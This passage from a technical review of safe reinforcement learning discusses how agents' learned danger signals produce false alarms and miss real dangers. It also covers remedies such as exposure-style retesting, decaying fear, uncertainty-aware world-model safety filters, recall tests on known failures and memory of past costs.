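Entering the region doesn't always correct a false alarm either. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance can slow people in correcting a false belief but can't by itself strengthen the belief, because every harmless visit should weaken it. They suggest that anxious people may treat a harmless visit as a near miss, taking their own fear as a sign that something terrible almost happened. Intrinsic fear has a similar flaw, because the robot is penalized each time it crosses the lobby safely, while the fear model gets no new example to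 learn from. To correct a false alarm, a designer has to add safe visits to the fear model's data, and preferably suspend the penalty while the agent collects them.

### Small tests

The most direct remedy is to make the agent enter the region it avoids, a little at a time. Therapists do this with anxious patients by having them face a feared situation without their usual precautions. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* cites an experiment in which people learned to press a button to avoid a shock. After the shocks stopped, those who could no longer press the button lost their fear faster than those who could.

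Moutoussis and colleagues simulated exposure treatment by removing the agent's option to jump. The exposure only had to weaken the avoidance enough for the agent to start learning from its own visits to the feared states again, even if those states had not returned all the way to neutral. This fits Krypotos and colleagues' report that patients improved about equally whether a session ended while their fear was high or after it had dropped.

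Requiring more experience before an agent avoids a region reduces false alarms but causes more accidents where the alarm was correct. If the delivery robot must complete ten trips on the shortcut before judging it, it abandons the good version 11% of the time instead of 43%. But on the bad version, it slips about 7.5 times before abandoning it, instead of 1.75.

That may be acceptable for dropped parcels. For severe harm, the price follows from Bayes' rule. If the agent thinks a region is safe with probability p, and a dangerous region would let a visit pass without harm with probability h, then after one harmless visit the probability becomes:

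p / (p + h(1 − p))

Suppose an agent starts with a probability of p = 0.2 that a region is safe. If a dangerous region would cause harm on half of all visits, five harmless visits raise p to 0.89. If it would cause harm on one visit in a hundred, five harmless visits raise p only to 0.21, and reaching 0.89 takes 345. In both cases, a region that really was dangerous would have a 97% chance of harming the agent before p reached 0.89. Testing for rarer harm therefore takes more visits and is just as risky, so the tests make sense only where the agent can survive and undo the harm, for example at low speed or at the edge of the region. The rule also can't help an agent that starts at p = 0, because no number of harmless visits will raise p.

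### Fear that fades with time

A designer can let fear scores decay so that the agent eventually retries regions it has avoided. Suppose a region has a score of 0.8, the score halves every 1,000 steps, and the agent enters when it reaches 0.1. The agent returns after 3,000 steps. If the region is safe, the agent stops avoiding it. If it is dangerous, the agent has an accident and the score goes back to 0.8. This repeats every 3,000 steps, causing 333 accidents in a million steps.

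Doubling the fear's half-life after every accident cuts the number of accidents to eight without delaying the first retest of a safe region, but eight is still too many if one is fatal. Maass's floor layers without lasting memory kept going back to harmful work. This shows the downside of fading fear but not its benefit, because they had no false alarm to correct.

### Evidence from others

An agent can correct a false alarm without risk to itself by learning from another agent's experience. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient who avoided coffee shops because she believed that all the customers were very well dressed and that people would mock her. She stood outside one for an hour, out of sight, and recorded what people wore. Most were dressed casually, and this alone gave her the courage to start going in.

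One patient's story is weak evidence, but Mentee, the agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, learned from its mentor in much the same way which cells of its grid were free of traps. The risk is that the other agent may differ in some way that matters. For example, ice that holds a light robot may not hold a heavy one. False alarms also spread this way, since people learn to fear dogs by watching a frightened person or by hearing that dogs attack.

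### Caution that shrinks as data grow

The last remedy ties caution to how much the agent knows. SOOPER, whose safety margin narrows as its models improve, is the best-tested of these remedies in artificial agents and stayed within its safety limit both in simulation and on a real car. Its bonus for uncertainty matters as much as the margin, because a cautious agent with no reason to collect data near the boundary would keep its wide margin forever. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* makes a similar point about people, who have little reason to check whether a threat is still real when they lose nothing by avoiding it.

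To learn whether an alarm is false, an agent needs data from the region it is avoiding. The flexible fear in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* depends instead on a running average of all the agent's recent prediction errors. An agent that settles into a familiar route makes few errors, so its fear weakens everywhere, including in places it has never tested. That would release it from a false alarm but weaken a correct one just as much.

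## Missed dangers: when harmful regions are judged safe

An internal signal can also miss a danger by rating a harmful region as safe. An accident usually exposes the mistake, but an agent that survives still learns nothing if the program that computes the signal can't learn from the accident.

### A penalty multiplied by zero

Shmueli and Shperberg train their *StarCraft* agents mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen, including the cost. They describe a small problem where this fails. The agent chooses once per episode between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe one, with reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0. The model's training data contain no example of the unsafe action's cost, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

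The agent maximises predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, where λ is the multiplier. The unsafe action has a predicted reward of 1 and a predicted cost of 0, so it scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1 however large λ becomes, and the agent always takes it. Each accident exceeds the cost limit and raises λ. With a step size of 0.1, λ reaches 100,000 after a million accidents, but the penalty is still zero. The real cost shows that something is wrong, but the agent can't use it to tell the two actions apart.

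Even a very weak prediction would eventually be enough. The agent switches to the safe action at about the point where λ times the predicted cost reaches 1:

| Predicted cost of the unsafe action | Accidents before the agent switches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0 | Never switches |

Shmueli and Shperberg's own program rescales predicted costs before applying the multiplier, so it would treat the first three rows alike. But rescaling can't separate two equal predictions.

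The example also assumes that the model never learns from the accidents. In their program, real episodes go back into the training data, so the model would probably learn to predict a frequent accident. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot add its own accidents to the data, and careful operators produce recordings without any. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robots whose operators step in whenever a collision is close. The recording ends before anything has gone wrong, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Because the data contain no collisions, existing methods may rate this final state as safe as any other.

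*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes dangers that a model underestimates from dangers that nobody specified. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room is an example of the second kind. Better predictions wouldn't prevent the damage, because nobody specified that the robot should avoid it.

### Choosing the most underestimated risk

A model that has seen plenty of accidents can still mislead an agent that searches for the lowest predicted risk. Suppose ten actions each have a true failure chance of 0.3. The agent's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of ten such errors averages −1.54 standard deviations, so the lowest estimate averages

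0.3 − 1.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15

The agent picks an action that looks half as dangerous as it is. The estimates are sound as a group, but the agent has selected the one that most understates the danger.

If ten candidate actions each have a true risk of 0.3, and the risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a filter that rejects every action with an estimated risk above 0.1 will still accept at least one about 21% of the time. The problem gets worse with more candidates. With 100, the number that Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative safety critic may draw, the lowest estimate would average 0.05. The effect should be smaller in practice because a neural network makes similar mistakes about similar actions, so real errors are usually less independent than this.

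Adding a safety margin to every estimate can cancel the effect, but the margin has to grow with the number of actions, from 1.54 standard deviations for ten actions to 2.51 for 100.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that estimation errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A critic whose estimates are all off by the same amount still ranks actions correctly, which is enough for rewards. But the agent also compares cost estimates with a limit, so if they are all too low, an unsafe policy may pass. The method therefore trains several cost critics and uses an upper estimate from the group, which reduces the range of policies the agent may use.

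An underestimate of cost can also spread backward from one state to earlier ones, because the agent updates each state's cost estimate using the lowest estimate in the next state. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that this explains many of the violations that constrained agents commit during training.

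### Underestimates in trained agents

Gao and colleagues measured the error by comparing critics' cost estimates with the average real cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested PID control of the multiplier and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Both methods' estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training. The comparison doesn't prove that selection caused the error, since a critic can also lag behind a changing policy.

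Shmueli and Shperberg found a similar gap in their world model. They compared its predicted cost over 14 steps with the real cost in 18 runs, and the prediction was too low in 17. With the learned multiplier, the prediction was about a third below the real cost in both a *StarCraft* battle and the two-legged running task, although the gap in the running task ranged from 4% to 68% between runs.

In the battle, the model's predictions of the cost at each recorded step were off by less than 1% on average. The larger error came from predicting what would happen next. The model predicted that the team would reach states with less cost ahead than the states it actually reached. A model can therefore estimate present harm accurately and still underestimate future harm.

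This looks like an agent exploiting its model, but the evidence is mixed. Shmueli and Shperberg found the same kind of optimism about future cost in related runs where the agents ignored cost altogether, so the search for low-cost actions can't be the only cause.

### When all the critics agree

One way to try to catch such errors is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on simulated walking robots. Each critic predicts both the task reward and a safety score, and the program lowers the safety score by a multiple of the spread between critics. It also uses the relationship between errors in the reward and safety predictions to avoid lowering the reward estimate more than necessary.

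In the main experiment, the safety signal combined staying upright with forward speed, so it varied from step to step. Over 1,000 test episodes, a humanoid robot trained with COP-Q fell 31 times on average, while one trained with separate pairs of critics for reward and safety fell 912 times.

Li, Zanger and colleagues then reduced the safety signal to a single bit, 1 while the robot was upright and 0 when it fell. Nearly every step now had the same signal, so the critics' estimates differed much less. COP-Q was no longer safer than the separate critics, and its training became particularly unstable for the humanoid and a one-legged hopping robot.

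The instability arises because COP-Q's correction to the reward estimate divides by the spread of the safety scores. When that spread is close to zero, a small error in measuring it can greatly change the result.

Close agreement also removes most of the safety margin. If three critics give a state scores of 60, 90 and 120, the standard deviation is 24.5, but with scores of 99, 100 and 101 it is only 0.8, so the program subtracts almost nothing, even if the correct score is 20. The ablation shows that disagreement is least useful when the feedback is a rare one-bit failure signal, which many safety critics depend on, though it didn't test whether the critics had missed particular dangers.

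### Confidently wrong on a slippery surface

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that critics and world models can miss an immediate danger. They trained a world model on 1,500 recorded runs of a simulated car among obstacles, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. A safety filter was supposed to take over if the predicted next state was rated too dangerous.

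One version of the filter was UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). It trains several networks to predict the next state and treats strong disagreement between them as a possible failure. This is the same pessimism about unknown regions that protects some exploring agents. In the slippery zone, disagreement barely changed and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. A map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The networks had probably seen similar positions and headings in training, and only the consequences of driving there had changed.

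Another filter, ACoFi, compares a critic's estimate with the target the critic learns from. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the estimate and the target came from the same wrong model and could match even when both were wrong.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next:

error = ‖observed state − predicted state‖

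Both states are lists of numbers that summarise the camera images. The program uses recent errors to set a radius q, then looks for the most dangerous state within that distance of the next prediction:

cautious safety value = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − predicted state‖ ≤ q

V is the filter's safety value, and lower values mean more danger. If the predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped, q grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

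They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recordings of failed and successful throws in 480 runs. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, UNISafe prevented many failures too, because the movement was unfamiliar. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the earlier filters rescued half as many failed throws as the new method. The delayed images still looked normal, so little in them would make the networks' predictions differ.

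In a simulated task where a robot arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures after the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, but it also raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled. A measure of uncertainty can therefore miss a danger in one task and raise false alarms in another.

The new method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't help if the first wrong prediction is fatal. Its theorem also gives only a weak bound at the settings used for the simulated arm. With 95% confidence, the share of steps on which the model's error exceeds the radius is at most 0.3 + 17/T, where T is the length of the episode, which allows 47% for 100 steps. Cao and Bansal state that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

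Comparing predictions with observations also can't reveal a harm that the filter has never learned to recognise. If the model perfectly predicts a fall into a pit but the filter rates the pit as safe, the prediction error stays at zero throughout the fall.

### Testing recall on known failures

A designer can test for missed dangers by measuring recall, the share of real dangers that the signal flags. Average accuracy is a poor substitute when dangers are rare. If 10 of 10,000 steps are dangerous, a model that rates every step as safe is 99.9% accurate but has a recall of zero.

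Shmueli and Shperberg say they still need to measure their model's recall on rare casualties, and they propose doing so on recorded episodes that the model did not train on. The model's small average error doesn't show that recall is high, because missed casualties and false alarms can cancel out in the average.

Xue and colleagues build a recall test into their method, PROCO. A large language model first turns a written description of the danger into a cost function, with instructions to make it stricter than the description. The function must flag every state in a set of at most 100 known failures. A function that flags everything would pass this test, so the program also checks that the share of safe recorded states it flags falls within a chosen range. If the function fails either test, the language model receives the results and writes another version. After a set number of attempts,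 the program keeps the best version so far, which may still miss some known failures.

PROCO then uses a learned model to generate possible continuations of the recordings, and labels the generated states with the cost function. This lets the agent learn that a robot was already in danger when its operator stepped in. Xue and colleagues report improvements of over 400% in safety performance when the recordings contained only safe behaviour. The method still depends on a correct description of the danger and a sufficiently accurate model.

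A signal with a perfect score on known failures can still miss new ones. If it flags all 100 failures in a random sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 3% of failures of the same kind. With 20 failures, the figure is 14%. But PROCO rewrites its function until it passes, so the same examples are no longer an independent test. A designer would need fresh failures to estimate how many new ones it misses. PROCO can also run without any known failures, and then recall can't be measured.

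An alarm can also come too late to prevent harm. In the simulated vase task, one filter without Cao and Bansal's correction intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. A recall test should therefore count an alarm only if the agent still has time to act on it.

Recall on known failures can show that a signal no longer detects a danger or never learned to, but it can't reveal kinds of failure that are missing from the test set. Designers can also test unfamiliar conditions, though only the ones they think to try. The slippery zone and the delayed images, for example, exposed errors that ordinary driving and throwing would have hidden.

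### Keeping failures in memory

Gao and colleagues try to correct underestimates during training by storing states in which the agent incurred a cost. Their method, MICE, adds an extra cost to new states that resemble the stored ones. For each of the ten nearest stored states, it computes a similarity:

similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

To get the extra cost, the program takes the square root of the sum of these similarities and rescales it. Before rescaling, the extra cost is 3.2 for a state identical to all ten, about 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from each, and 0.1 for a state at a distance of 1. The program reduces the weight of this cost when the critic's estimates become too high.

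In simulated navigation and running tasks, agents trained with MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often than those trained with earlier methods, and earned similar or better reward. MICE's cost estimates were also closer to the real costs. To test whether the memory mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The agents earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every estimate by the same amount therefore worked less well than raising the estimates near known dangers.

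Memory can correct an underestimate of danger near a past failure, but it can't help with dangers the agent has never met. MICE also fills its memory with unsafe states from the previous version of the policy. Once the agent has learned to avoid a danger, examples of it may disappear from memory. The agent could then forget the danger, which is the problem that permanent lists of danger states were meant to solve.

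The experiments also gave the agent exact costs from the simulator. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, and suggest storing states with high expected future cost instead of relying on a single reading. The memory would then depend partly on the estimates it is supposed to correct. For driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, they suggest filling the memory from existing recordings.

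### Checking against the real world

The remaining remedy is to measure harm without using the agent's own estimates. In the ten-action example, an independent estimate of the chosen action's risk would average 0.3, the correct value, because its error did not affect the choice. Similarly, if a designer tests ten policies and keeps the one with the fewest accidents, that policy's test score probably overstates its safety, and only new test runs can show by how much.

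Shmueli and Shperberg set their multiplier from the cost of real episodes for a similar reason. When they used the cost predicted by the world model instead, the multiplier rose less than half as far, the average cost was about a fifth higher, and the agents won equally often. With three runs each, the difference in cost is within the normal variation between runs, but its direction is consistent with the model underestimating cost.

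*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that calculating an expected cost exactly would require infinitely many runs, so researchers can only estimate it. As with SOOPER, a limit on expected cost also allows a rare disaster. If 99 runs have no cost and one has a cost of 900, the average is 9, which satisfies a limit of 10. Ten runs drawn at random from those 100 would miss the disastrous one 90% of the time.

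Outside measurements can show that a signal is too optimistic without showing why, and in the two-action problem they left the agent with no better action to choose. When the actual harm exceeds the predicted harm, a designer has to find out whether the model lacks examples, predicts the wrong future, or predicts the right future but misjudges how harmful it is. Running the tests more times won't reveal a harm that they don't record.
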